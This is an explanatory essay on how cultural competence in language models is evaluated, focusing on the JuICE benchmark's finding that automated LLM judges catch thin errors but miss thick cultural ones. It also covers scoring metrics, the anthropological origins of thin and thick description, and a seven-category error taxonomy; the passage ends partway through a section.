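# Cultural competence in language model evaluation: why automated judges catch surface mistakes and miss deeper cultural errors

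## What is being tested, and how automated judges work

In research on language models, cultural competence is the ability to write for people of a particular culture in a way they find appropriate. Researchers test it by giving a model questions or writing tasks and grading its responses. People used to grade the responses that required careful reading, but since 2023 researchers have often used another language model, called a judge, instead.

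In an example from *JuICE* (2026), a language model writes a story set in Bangladesh and sends its character to a coffee shop. The grammar is correct and nothing in the sentence is false, since Bangladesh has coffee shops. But a Bangladeshi reader would expect a *tong er dokan*, a roadside tea stall, and would find the scene wrong. Researchers at KAIST in South Korea, Google and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia built *JuICE*, a benchmark (a fixed set of test material with agreed answers), to measure whether automated judges catch such mistakes.

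The story requires three abilities, and it is easy to mistake one for proof of the others. The model has to write in the language. It has to know facts about Bangladesh, such as that people there buy tea at roadside stalls. And it has to write what members of the culture accept as fitting, which here means choosing a tea stall without being asked about tea. A model could answer every question about Bangladeshi drinks correctly and still set the story in a coffee shop.

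There is some evidence that a model can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, asked GPT-4 the same everyday questions in Korean about South Korea and North Korea, and it scored 31.63 percentage points lower on the North. Fluency in Korean can hardly explain a gap of that size, but part of it may come from the answer key, because the team found very few North Korean annotators and had to relax its residence rule for them. Oh, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Everywhere*, give a small Korean example of the difference between language and fit. Opening a reply with the Korean for "Good question!" is grammatical and asserts no fact, but the phrase follows English conversational habits and sounds awkward.

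*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "cultural competence" to health care, where it meant a practitioner's ability to care well for patients with diverse values and beliefs. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (Bhatt and Diaz, 2024) takes its definition from research on intercultural communication, where the term means communicating effectively and appropriately with audiences from other social and cultural backgrounds. That research divides the ability into attitudes (including awareness of one's own position), knowledge of a culture, and skill in using that knowledge. *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025) includes all three in its definition. Bhatt and Diaz apply only knowledge and skill to language models, which is sensible because those are the parts that show up in text.

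Other definitions have a different emphasis. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) defines cultural competence as responding appropriately to regional norms, moral frameworks, idioms and socio-political identities. Varadarajan and colleagues want a model to infer a user's values from hints in the conversation, because two people with the same background may keep different customs. All of these definitions require someone to decide what is appropriate. Most tests so far avoid that decision or reduce it to something easier to mark.

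### Four kinds of test

Early tests asked closed questions. For *BLEnD*, native annotators wrote questions about daily life, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack, and the team turned them into 500 templates covering food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. Five local people answered each question for each of 16 countries and regions. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries. The models of 2024 averaged 79.22% on the United States in English and 12.18% on Ethiopia in Amharic. Those scores are now out of date, but the format is still in use. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,696 human-written questions on 45 regions. Closed questions are easy to mark and need no judge, but they cover only what somebody thought to ask, which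 is partly why Oh and colleagues complain of a "trivia-centered paradigm".

A second approach starts from a list of norms. *CultureBank* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) extracted about 12,000 descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok comments and 11,000 from Reddit, each supported by at least five comments. A language model then turned each TikTok description into a situation and a question. For example, the norm that people do not tip in Japan became a question about which gesture expresses thanks there. The model under test answers in free prose, and GPT-4 decides whether the norm follows from the answer. GPT-4 scored 66.1 out of 100 when marking its own answers. This test is closer to ordinary use than a quiz, but the mark depends only on that one norm, so nothing else in the answer affects it.

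Checking every claim in an answer covers more of it. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) gathered about 1,500 questions in 23 languages, each more likely to be asked by people from the culture in question than by anyone else, and had models answer at paragraph length. In the first version, software checked only whether an answer was in the right language and free of runaway repetition. Native speakers judged the facts and omissions, and they rated answers to culturally specific questions well below answers to general ones. The 2025 version, as *JuICE* describes it, uses VeriScore, which breaks an answer into atomic claims (statements small enough to be true or false by themselves) and looks for outside evidence on each. The coffee shop would probably pass this check, since the evidence would show that Bangladesh has coffee shops.

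The remaining approach is to let the model write and then grade the writing as a whole. In 2024, Bhatt and Diaz had six models write explanations and children's stories for people of 193 nationalities, but they compared the vocabulary instead of using a judge to grade the texts. The stories varied by nationality. For example, an American child found a red apple in the park, and an Indian child played near a mango tree. But countries with similar values in international surveys got only slightly more similar texts, and Bhatt and Diaz conclude from this that tests of knowledge and tests of writing do not correlate. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because it compared survey data about countries with word overlap between texts and never gave a model both kinds of test. It does show that survey values don't predict well what a model will write.

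Later work scores the content of answers. Vo and Koyejo (2025), in *CURE*, placed models in realistic situations and rated their replies for coverage, specificity, connotation and coherence. They found that tests of correctness alone had made the same models look more competent than they were. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), which concerns the Igbo people of Nigeria, compares human graders with a Gemini judge. Open answers get 0 to 2 points on each of four criteria, with separate marks for linguistic quality and pragmatic proficiency, so fluency doesn't raise an answer's pragmatic score.

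*CCBENCH* shows how much such a test can depend on its judge. Varadarajan and colleagues created 60 fictional people from six cultures, gave each one a history of 18 conversations that hinted at which customs they followed, and had models answer their health questions. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested, wrote a checklist for each person and counted how many items an answer satisfied. By that count, even the best models gave culturally appropriate advice only 20% to 30% of the time. To check the judge, two people marked 50 answers. They agreed with each other on 74% and with the judge on 64% and 62%. Varadarajan and colleagues call the scoring a robust proxy for human opinion, but that seems too strong when only 50 answers were checked and the judge agreed with each person at least ten points less often than the two people agreed with each other.

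### What a judge does, and why people rely on it

A judge is usually an ordinary language model prompted to mark answers. In *JuICE*, the prompt contains the user's question, the complete answer, and one line of the answer to examine. The judge returns a list of the errors it finds, which may be empty. Each entry contains an error span (the stretch of words the judge marks as wrong), a reason, and a label for a cultural error, a linguistic error or both. The basic prompt does not explain what a cultural error is, so the judge has to rely on whatever notion of one it learned in training.

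Most judges return much less than this. The one in *CultureBank* gives a verdict on a single norm, and the one in *CCBENCH* ticks items on a checklist. Others score the whole answer, or read two answers and pick the better one. An overall score makes it easy to compare models, but it doesn't show whether the judge noticed the coffee shop.

Automated judges replaced human graders mainly because people are slow, expensive and, for many languages, hard to recruit. Older automatic methods counted the words an answer shared with a reference answer, but Arora and colleagues point out that for long answers these counts do not track what human readers prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) then compared strong models' judgments with those of 58 experts and thousands of volunteer users. The models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the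 experts agreed among themselves, which gave developers with thousands of answers to mark a strong reason to stop hiring graders.

The experiment, however, was in English and measured which of two chatbots people preferred. Much less work has tested judges in other languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of judging outside English, reports a search of the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, as of November 2025. Of 650 papers that mentioned judging by language models, 33 used it in multilingual settings or for languages with few digital resources. A search of titles and abstracts will miss some papers, but the share is small even allowing for that. The survey also lists failings already known from English. A judge's verdict can change with the order of the two answers, and judges tend to favour longer answers and answers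 they generated themselves.

A judge's blind spots matter outside research papers because developers use judges to rank models. If a judge misses a kind of error, a model that avoids that error ranks no higher for doing so. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a typical arrangement, since superseded, in which GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 difficult requests with those of a fixed baseline model.

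Developers also use judges in training, which *FairJudge* (2026) calls preference-based alignment and lists beside evaluation as a standard use. The judge picks a winner from two answers to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to write like the winner. Suppose one story is set at the tea stall and the other in the coffee shop. A judge that rates the two settings equally will decide on other grounds, perhaps length. Over many thousands of comparisons, the model then learns to write longer stories without learning to prefer the tea stall. If the developer checks the result with a similar judge, the check will probably miss the problem too.

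### How researchers score a judge

To find out what an automated judge misses, researchers need a list of errors that people have already found. Suppose native readers, people who have lived long in the culture and assess the text as members of it, mark 10 errors in a set of answers. The judge flags 8 passages, 4 of which match errors on the list.

| Measure | What it gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
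| Precision | Share of the judge's flags that match a known error | 4 / 8 = 0.50 |
| Recall | Share of the known errors that the judge finds | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.40 / 0.90 = 0.44 |

Raising one share tends to lower the other. A judge that flags every sentence finds all the errors but has very low precision, while a judge that flags only one blatant mistake has perfect precision but finds almost none of the errors. F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares, stays close to the lower one, so both judges would score poorly. The best judge in *JuICE* reached an F1 of 0.51. Precision can be misleading in this field because a flag without a match may be a false alarm or a real error that the native readers overlooked. Recall is also limited, since it covers only the errors that somebody wrote down.

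Kappa measures agreement between two raters, whether people or models, after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. The correction matters because errors are fairly rare, so raters will often agree by chance that a sentence is clean. Suppose two raters each mark 20 of 100 sentences as faulty and give the same verdict on 84. If they had placed their marks at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Shi and colleagues report a kappa of 0.87 for two people choosing the more culturally aware of two answers. Varadarajan and colleagues report raw agreement for their judge, so some of the 62% to 64% may be due to chance.

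Rank correlation applies when a judge's scores are used to rank several models. One common version, Kendall's tau, is based on how many pairs of items two rankings put in the same order. Bhatt and Diaz used a variant of it to compare countries. Five models make ten pairs. If the judge and the native readers agree on eight pairs and disagree on two, tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A high value means that the judge ranks the models roughly as readers would. The judge can do this while missing the coffee shop mistake every time, as long as all the models make it about equally often.

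## Thin and thick description, from anthropology to AI evaluation

*JuICE* classes the coffee shop as a thick error, a mistake that takes interpretation to see. Thin errors are surface or checkable mistakes, such as a misspelt word or a wrong date. The terms come from Gilbert Ryle, a British philosopher who wrote in the 1960s about how to describe what a person is doing. Anthropologists borrowed them from Ryle, and AI researchers then borrowed them from anthropologists. The meaning shifted slightly each time.

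### Twitches, winks and sheep

Ryle's late essays are about silent thought. An observer of Rodin's *Penseur* (*The Thinker*) sees only a man sitting still, and the essays' central question, according to the London Review of Books' *Ryle Remembered*, is how to characterise what he is doing.

Ryle also had a simpler example, which Geertz (1973) retells in *The Interpretation of Cultures*. Two boys rapidly contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy clumsily copies the wink to make fun of it, perhaps after practising at home in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement every time, and the thin description, "rapidly contracting his right eyelids", fits all the boys. A thick description includes what each boy is doing, such as rehearsing a parody in front of the mirror.

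Ryle held that the boy is doing one thing when he winks, not moving his eyelid and separately sending a signal. The movement counts as a wink because he makes it deliberately where people treat it as a conspiratorial signal. To recognize the wink, an observer has to know the convention and the situation, because a closer look at the eyelid would not reveal either.

Clifford Geertz, an American anthropologist, argued that anthropologists' work is thick description. His example is from the Moroccan highlands in 1912. Robbers killed two visitors of a Jewish trader named Cohen and stole his goods. A traditional trade pact entitled Cohen to four or five times the value of the goods, so he and an allied sheikh seized the flock of the robbers' tribe and negotiated a payment of 500 sheep. The French authorities, who had banned such pacts, did not believe his account. They accused him of spying for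 the rebels, imprisoned him and took the sheep. An accurate count of the sheep would not explain why the Berbers saw them as compensation while the French saw them as grounds for suspicion.

For Geertz, culture is the context in which such actions make sense rather than a force that causes them. He held that an anthropologist's account interprets other people's interpretations, and that only a member of the culture can give a first-hand one. This supports using native readers as the standard for evaluating an automated judge, although a first-hand interpretation can still be mistaken.

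### Thick concepts

In 1985 the moral philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "thick concept" for ideas such as cruelty and selfishness, which both describe and evaluate. Calling an act selfish normally criticises it, but also implies that the person put their own interests first to some degree. "Good" and "wrong" are thin concepts because they evaluate an act while barely describing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* suggests that Williams took the label from Ryle and Geertz, but points out that a thick description need not evaluate anything. For example, "He winked at his friend" is a thick description that neither praises nor blames the boy.

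The two uses of "thin" differ even more, because Ryle's thin description contains no evaluation and Williams's thin concept is almost entirely evaluative. A judge's rating of 7 out of 10 for a story is thin in Williams's sense, while a wrong date in the story is thin only in the sense that comes from Ryle.

AI researchers who use these terms mostly use them in the anthropological sense. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) draws mainly on Geertz, and *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses Ryle and Geertz to criticise attempts to infer human values from behaviour. In one of Geertz's cases, a man at a Balinese cockfight stakes a large part of his yearly income, at even odds, on a bird that is clearly outmatched. The bet is senseless as gambling but reasonable as a way to support allies and save face. A system that inferred the man's values from the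 bet alone would get them badly wrong.

*JuICE* conflates thick description with thick concepts. It adapts its cultural categories from *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), which it describes in one place as drawing on thick concepts and in another as extending Geertz. The second account is accurate, because Qadri and colleagues build on Ryle and Geertz. They use "thick concepts" to mean things like cultural representation, which people need social knowledge to assess.

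The mix-up does little harm to the benchmark, but the distinction is useful for thinking about judges. A native reader has to understand what a detail means, which is Geertz's subject. The reader also has to decide whether the detail is, for example, disrespectful or stilted, which are thick concepts in Williams's sense. A judge could fail at either step. *JuICE* gives the example of a story that describes the scent of jasmine (*melati*) as a pleasant smell of an Indonesian city, when Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A judge might not identify that association, or it might identify it and still not mark the sentence as wrong.

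### What people in South Asia objected to in AI images

Qadri and colleagues at Google Research developed the categories by studying generated images. They held workshops with 37 people (11 from Sri Lanka, 11 from Pakistan and 15 from India). Each participant first wrote prompts about their own culture, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of the Wazir Khan Mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images and asked each person whether they were good representations, deliberately leaving "good" and "representation" undefined. The participants then spent about four hours discussing the images and trying new prompts together.

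Some of the complaints were about plain errors. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct picture of the Lotus Tower, the tallest structure in their country. There is only one Lotus Tower, so anyone can check the picture against a photograph.

Other complaints were harder to settle that way. One image showed people boating at a gurudwara, a Sikh place of worship. An Indian participant said nobody does that. Another showed women wearing jewellery at a press club in Pakistan. A participant objected that women go there to protest, and these looked as if they had come for a picnic. A Sri Lankan new year scene combined Tamil clothing with lanterns that looked Chinese. Sri Lankan participants also said the images lacked post offices, railway stations and beaches. Participants in Pakistan complained that all the men had beards. A bearded man is plausible in any single image, but showing only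 bearded men repeated a Western stereotype.

The usual measures were not designed to catch such things. Some compare generated images statistically with reference images, some use software to classify skin tone as a sign of diversity, and others use crowdworkers' scores on narrow scales. Qadri and colleagues sorted the complaints into five dimensions (incorrectness, missingness, specificity, coherence and connotation) and consider existing measures well suited only to the first. They did not run those measures on the same images, so they are inferring what the measures miss from how they work. The inference is convincing for the beards, since a bearded man looks much like the bearded men in a reference set, but weaker for the lanterns, which a good image classifier might well flag as Chinese.

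The participants could not always explain their objections, and several resorted to remarks such as "there's a vibe". Their knowledge was also quite local, and people from the same country learned about each other's customs during the workshops.

Qadri and colleagues recommend keeping thin measures for things like landmarks and adding thick evaluations for the rest. They want communities to help decide what to measure, because evaluators who can only fill in a researcher's rating scale cannot report problems it leaves out. They also want evaluators to talk to each other, since discussion changed what the participants noticed and brought out disagreements about what an image should show. They admit that this takes time and does not scale well. A language model that could detect what the participants noticed would save much of that time, so it matters whether automated judges can do this.

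### From pictures to text

Qadri and colleagues left open how to do thick evaluation of text, which differs from images in what it has to specify. An image generator has to draw a sari in a particular style, and an Indian participant could tell that the style was not Marathi. A story can just say "sari". The writer then avoids getting the style wrong, but is more likely to produce prose so general that it would fit almost anywhere. Omissions are also harder to call errors in a text, since every story leaves out nearly all details.

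Text also contains explicit claims that a fact-checker can test one at a time, and its tone and register can be wrong even when every word is correct. *JuICE* therefore adds linguistic errors to the cultural ones, making seven categories in all, and counts failures of tone and register as thick errors.

The larger change is in the procedure. In *JuICE*, two native readers marked each answer independently and explained in their own words what was wrong. An error entered the final data only if every human validator accepted it. This gives researchers a definite set of errors to compare an automated judge's findings with. But the procedure omits the group discussion that Qadri and colleagues recommended, and it excludes errors that only some native readers see.

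### Thick is not the same as hard, rare, subjective or implicit

The definition of a thick error can't depend on whether judges have trouble with it. If it did, the finding that judges miss thick errors would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

Whether an error is thin or thick does not depend on how hard it is to avoid or to spot. The image model kept failing to draw the Lotus Tower correctly, but the error is thin because the drawing can be checked against a photograph. The coffee shop is a thick error, even though a Bangladeshi reader spots it easily.

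An error about a little-known custom can still be thin. In Skardu, in northern Pakistan, people celebrate the holiday of Nauroz with a contest in which the person whose egg breaks loses. A participant in the same workshop had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If a story had the owner of the broken egg win, the error would be thin because anyone who looked up the rules could correct it.

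Geertz argues that thick meaning, like that of a wink, is public, so people can be wrong about it. Kommers and colleagues mention the thumbs-up, which signals approval in Western countries and can express contempt in parts of the Middle East and Africa. A visitor who uses it there may have insulted somebody, whatever they meant by it. A thick error is therefore more than a matter of personal taste, and a reader who merely prefers happy endings has not found a cultural error in a sad one.

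Finally, a text can imply something false without stating it. If a character drives all the way from Delhi to Colombo, the story implies that a road crosses the sea to Sri Lanka. The mistake is implicit, but it is thin because a reader can catch it by checking a map. The jasmine error, by contrast, can be explicit, as when a narrator says that the scent makes the city feel cheerful.

### Are thick errors only facts that nobody has written down?

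A sceptic could accept all these examples and still deny that thick errors are a separate kind. The argument has three premises.

1. A native reader who objects to a passage relies on something that members of the culture know, such as the association between jasmine and funerals.
2. Somebody could write down whatever it is they know.
3. Once it is written down, anyone can check a passage against it, as they would check any other fact.

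If all three are true, a thick error is a thin error whose fact is missing from the list, and a complete list would remove the distinction. The argument is stronger than it may look, because the association with jasmine can be stated in one sentence and the native readers in *JuICE* wrote an explanation for every error they marked. Someone who says "There's a vibe" may just not have found the words yet.

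Geertz was arguing against a similar idea from the anthropologist Ward Goodenough, who had defined culture as whatever a person must know or believe to behave acceptably in a society. On this view, an anthropologist's job is to write out the rules. Geertz replied by comparing culture to a Beethoven quartet, which hardly anyone would equate with its score or with the knowledge needed to play it. He may be right about what culture is, but his comparison doesn't answer the sceptic, because someone with the score can still catch a wrong note.

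The better reply is that the third premise ignores context. Suppose one entry on the list is that jasmine suggests funerals. A judge that flagged every mention of jasmine would be wrong about a story set at a funeral, and about one whose author wants the scent to unsettle the reader. The list could include these exceptions, but somebody would still have to decide, without help from the list, whether a given story is meant to unsettle. Ryle made a general argument of this form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* sets out. If people had to consult a further rule every time they applied one, they could never begin. So they must be able to apply some rules without consulting anything, and written rules only summarise what people were already doing.

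People can also use conventions to joke or deceive. Once everybody knows that a wink signals a conspiracy, a boy can parody a wink, or fake one to make others suspect a conspiracy that does not exist. The entry "a wink signals a conspiracy" gives the wrong reading in both cases. Adding entries for parodies and fakes would help, but they would not cover a parody of a fake.

Philosophers have a related argument about thick concepts. John McDowell asked whether an outsider could learn to apply a community's moral words without understanding the values behind them. For example, someone who cannot imagine the sexual morality that gives "lewd" its point would have trouble predicting which new cases insiders would call lewd, because the cases may have nothing in common except what insiders think of them. This would count against the sceptic's list, but the argument is contested. Some philosophers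 reply that "lewd" still combines a description with a separate evaluation, and that the word's meaning leaves some details of the description open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* notes, using rudeness as its example, that many also think the evaluation can change with context. That is a problem for any list that records a fixed value for each word.

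The distinction survives, but in a weaker form. The reply shows that a map settles whether there is a road to Colombo, but a written statement about jasmine does not settle whether a particular sentence is wrong. It does not show that cultural knowledge is impossible to put into words. The difference is one of degree, as Kommers and colleagues also say of thin and thick descriptions. A list could still be useful, because a judge given information about jasmine and funerals may be more likely to catch the cheerful jasmine.

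The reply also does not show that a language model must fail. Ryle's argument is a problem for a system that can only look up explicit rules, but a language model learns from enormous numbers of examples of how people use words. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* argues that figures such as gross domestic product or a post's share count strip away context, and it concludes from how language models learn that they could at least partly automate the production and use of thick descriptions. This is a position paper, though, and its optimism rests on the models' general ability with language. A model with that ability could still write fluent interpretations that local readers reject.

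Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, consider the evaluators. They draw on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, for the ideas that meaning depends on context, that several readings can be valid, and that valid readings can conflict. They also argue that a reader's background and a work have too many possible connections for anyone to compute a definitive interpretation. This is a stronger argument against listing every connection than against judging a work, because native readers can see that the coffee shop is wrong without working through every possible connection.

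They advise repeating benchmarks over time, including people in them, and measuring the cultural context as well as the model's output. *JuICE* includes people, but it records their readings once and then reduces a judge's performance to figures such as F1. Those figures are thin because they don't describe what any passage means. They can still show how many thick errors a judge finds, because the native readers interpreted the text when they marked it.

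## Seven kinds of language and cultural error

*JuICE* sorts errors into seven categories, two for language and five for culture, and classifies each category, rather than each error, as thin or thick. Explicit linguistic errors and cultural inaccuracies are thin, and the other five categories are thick. A language model did most of the sorting, following a prompt that defines each category and gives two examples of it. The team presumably chose these examples as clear cases, but several are not.

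### Errors of language

An explicit linguistic error is a mechanical mistake, such as bad grammar, a misspelling, a literal translation that misuses a word, or text in the wrong language. It is wrong whatever the social setting. For example, one response translated "fresh soy milk" as *kacang kedelai*, which means "soybean". Soy milk is *susu kedelai*. A judge needs only ordinary Indonesian vocabulary to catch this error, and could confirm it with a dictionary.

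Before the native readers saw the responses, the team had a language model proofread them for grammar, spelling and punctuation. Such proofreading can easily miss a wrong word that is spelled correctly, so the explicit errors left in the benchmark are probably harder to spot than the typos and grammar slips the name suggests.

An implicit linguistic error is a failure of tone, register or sociolinguistic nuance. The text may be grammatical but sound unnatural, or it may ignore unspoken rules about how people talk to each other. One response used the English slogan "Nailed It!" to encourage Korean students. The phrase is colloquial, so even students who study English might not understand it at once or feel encouraged by it. A Korean product would more likely use *hwaiting*, a common cheer, or *hapgyeok*, which means passing an exam. The slogan is correct English, so to catch the error a judge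 has to know what Koreans say to someone facing an exam and consider how the English phrase would sound to a student.

### Errors of culture

A cultural inaccuracy is a checkable false statement about a culture. Qadri and colleagues limited incorrectness to physical things, but *JuICE* also includes traditions, local ingredients, historical events, institutions and the make-up of the population. In one example, a response mentions environmental science as a degree at Universitas Gadjah Mada, one of the institutions behind the benchmark. The university has no bachelor's programme of that name, and the closest is environmental geography. To catch the error, a judge would need the university's list of programmes, which it could look up. Little in the response itself would indicate a mistake, since many large universities offer such a degree.

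Cultural incoherence means combining real elements in a way that is jarring or highly unnatural in its setting. A response about snacks for an amusement park suggested filling a pizza cone with *capcay*, a Chinese-Indonesian dish of stir-fried vegetables. Indonesians eat both pizza and *capcay*. The objection is that the sauce in *capcay* would make the dough soggy and the snack messy, when people were supposed to be able to eat it while walking. To see the problem, a judge has to know how *capcay* is served and connect that with the purpose of the snack, rather than only check that the dish exists.

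A specificity error gets the scope of a cultural concept wrong. The model may apply a trait to a whole population, treat a broad norm as a narrow one, or merge regional variations into one. One response referred to school activities as *kegiatan keagamaan/pengajian*. The first term means religious activities in general, and *pengajian* means Islamic recitation or study. The slash suggests that they are the same, which assumes that the students are Muslim in a country that officially recognises six religions. A judge that translates both terms correctly could still miss the error, because a slash can also mean "or". To catch it, the judge has to recognise that a reader from another religion would read the phrase as excluding them.

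A connotation error mishandles the symbolic or emotional weight that something carries in a culture, for example by treating a sacred object as a trivial commodity or using wording with unintended negative associations. In one example, a story calls the scent of jasmine "typically a harbinger of peace". According to the explanation in the data, the words *kakek* (grandfather) and *pendopo* (a Javanese pavilion) indicate a Javanese setting, where a sudden strong smell of jasmine suggests that a spirit is present and people may feel reverence or fear. To catch the error, the judge has to infer the setting from two words, know what the scent means there, and notice that the story presents it as comforting.

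Missingness is the absence of context without which an answer is incomplete or generic. *JuICE* is stricter than Qadri and colleagues, counting only "critical, non-negotiable" context whose omission leaves the response hollow. In the main example, a response lists Indonesia's religious minorities as Hindus, *Kristen* (Protestants), Buddhists and followers of local beliefs. It omits Confucians and Catholics, whose religions are both officially recognised.

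The list includes Christians but still omits Catholics, because in the official Indonesian classification *Kristen* means Protestant and Catholicism is a separate religion. A judge that translated the list into English would probably notice only the missing Confucians. Omissions are hard to detect in any case, because every item on the list is correct.

The benchmark also has an eighth class, logical errors, for reasoning failures unrelated to language or culture. An example is listing a "watch sticker" instead of a watch among the things to bring to an exam. The team analysed these errors separately and counted them as neither thin nor thick.

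### Where the categories overlap

The missing religions are a thick error by category, but checking for them is a thin task, because anyone can compare the response with the government's list of six religions. The reader does first have to decide whether the response's list was meant to be complete or only to give a few examples, but it ends with "local beliefs", which makes it sound complete.

The claim that Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites is similar. The prompt lists it as a specificity error because it makes a broad norm too narrow. According to the explanation, however, the claim is simply inaccurate, since people generally expect modest clothes in malls, in markets and at formal events too. A decent travel guide could correct it. The best argument for keeping it among the thick errors is the word "required". An expectation is weaker than a requirement, so the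 claim might be strictly true and still mislead a visitor about what to pack.

Another example seems to be misclassified in the opposite direction. In a story set in an American city, a bus driver steps into the road and directs other buses by shouting, although a traffic officer is present. This is labelled a cultural inaccuracy in the prompt, which makes it thin. But a story can show a driver exceeding his authority without stating anything false. In the explanation, the action "feels unrealistic" for a bus driver, which is how readers usually describe incoherence. Qadri and colleagues classed behaviour that does not fit local norms as incoherence.

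The distinction between explicit and implicit linguistic errors has the same problem. One response contained the phrase "hwangap 60", although *hwangap* already means a 60th birthday. The prompt lists this as an explicit error, but the explanation describes the phrase as repetitive and unidiomatic, and the definition of an implicit error includes awkward phrasing.

Other overlaps are between two thick categories. In one story, a character in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda during a big football match. In the prompt, this is an example of missingness because the beer is missing. Most people would drink beer during such a match, and Koreans have a word, *chimaek*, for fried chicken and beer together. But the reader's complaint is about the soda that is there. According to the explanation, drinking soda in a sports bar is possible and only "slightly out of place". That fits incoherence reasonably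 well, and it hardly meets the requirement that the missing context be non-negotiable. The coffee shop in Bangladesh is similarly ambiguous, because the error could be the presence of the coffee shop or the absence of the tea stall. Almost any wrong detail displaces a right one, so missingness needs a stricter rule than the soda example suggests.

Stereotypes count as specificity errors when they are explicit and as connotation errors when subtle framing creates a negative association. In one story, a Black man who has spent years in a noisy factory "didn't seem like the obvious choice for a tutor". The prompt lists this as a connotation error because the sentence can suggest that his race and background make him unsuitable, though the explanation allows that the author may have meant to report other people's prejudice. The category of such a sentence depends on whether the reader finds the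 stereotype explicit or subtle.

A single passage can also contain two errors. Under the heading "inclusion", a Korean plan for a school activity suggests that students in wheelchairs "pass" or have their results scored separately. According to the annotation, "pass" is an informal borrowing from English, and letting these students sit out contradicts the idea of inclusion when they could be referees or coaches instead. The prompt labels the whole passage an implicit linguistic error, but more polite wording would not make the plan inclusive.

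Some of this is unavoidable, since any list of categories will have borderline cases. But these examples also served as instructions for the language model that sorts the other errors. If the soda is given as an example of missingness, the model may put more out-of-place details in that category.

A separate attempt at such a list divides things differently. Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, worked with 19 people from five African communities, who annotated illustrated AI stories about everyday life with diabetes and then discussed them in groups. From the discussions the team drew eight ways in which stories go wrong:

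- substitution of another community's markers
- violation of norms
- omission
- forced insertion of a cultural detail into a generic story
- the wrong language variety or tone
- conflict between text and image
- stereotyping
- hallucination

Many of these errors would also fit categories in *JuICE*. A story that describes a dance as a food would contain a cultural inaccuracy, and the Brazilian-sounding Portuguese that Mozambican readers noticed would be an implicit linguistic error. But Ochieng and colleagues' list has a separate category for stereotyping and none for connotation. Readers from three communities outside Zimbabwe also objected to the Zimbabwean food *sadza* in stories about their own communities. Ochieng and colleagues call this substitution. In *JuICE* it could be an inaccuracy if the story presents *sadza* as local, incoherence if *sadza* merely appears on the table, or a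 specificity error if the model has merged several African cuisines. The two studies found similar complaints, so the complaints are probably not a product of either list, but how they are categorized depends much more on who drew up the list.

### How reliably raters apply the categories

In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) asked trained annotators to choose a category for each misrepresentation they marked in stories about India. The native readers in *JuICE* only said whether an error was cultural or linguistic and explained it in their own words. The researchers' categories therefore could not influence what the readers noticed, but somebody else had to sort thousands of explanations afterwards.

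The team labelled some errors by hand as examples and had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the rest. The model received the user's request, the full response, the marked words and the explanation, and had to return exactly one category, so it could not label the soda error as both missingness and incoherence. The same model had already rewritten the explanations in uniform English. The team checked 200 of the rewritten annotations and found two with added details and none with a new factual mistake, so the rewriting is unlikely to have distorted the explanations much.

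Sorting the errors into categories is less certain. On a sample of 191 errors, kappa was 0.56 between the model and a human and 0.59 between humans, which the team calls moderate agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on 20% to 30% of the errors, which is plausible for eight classes of unequal size, then two raters agreed on about 65% to 71% of them and put roughly one in three into different categories.

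The difference between 0.56 and 0.59 is too small to mean anything in a sample of 191. Gemini agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a fair reason to use it for labelling. The agreement scores are weaker support for the categories, because two people who had read the same explanation often disagreed about the label, and in those cases there may be no correct one.

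The raters also had a fairly easy task, because somebody had already found and explained the error. Translation research gives an idea of how people do without that help. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared independent rounds of human annotation in which people had to find each error and name its type. Agreement between rounds, measured by F1, was 0.51 when any overlap between the marked words counted as a match. When the type had to match as well, it fell to 0.37 for mistranslation, 0.07 for wording inappropriate to the context, and 0.00 for register.

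The last two figures are weak evidence that thick errors are especially hard to agree on, because agreement was also low for grammar (0.18) and spelling (0.14). Register errors were also among the less common types, which generally had lower agreement. The safer conclusion is that people find it hard to mark and name errors consistently, even thin ones. If native readers had to find and classify the errors in *JuICE* unaided, they would probably agree less than the kappa of 0.59 suggests.

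### What this does to results by category

The share of thick errors in the benchmark (40.5% of 7,470) and any measure of a judge's performance on a particular category both depend on these labels. The effect of wrong labels depends on whether the mislabeling is random.

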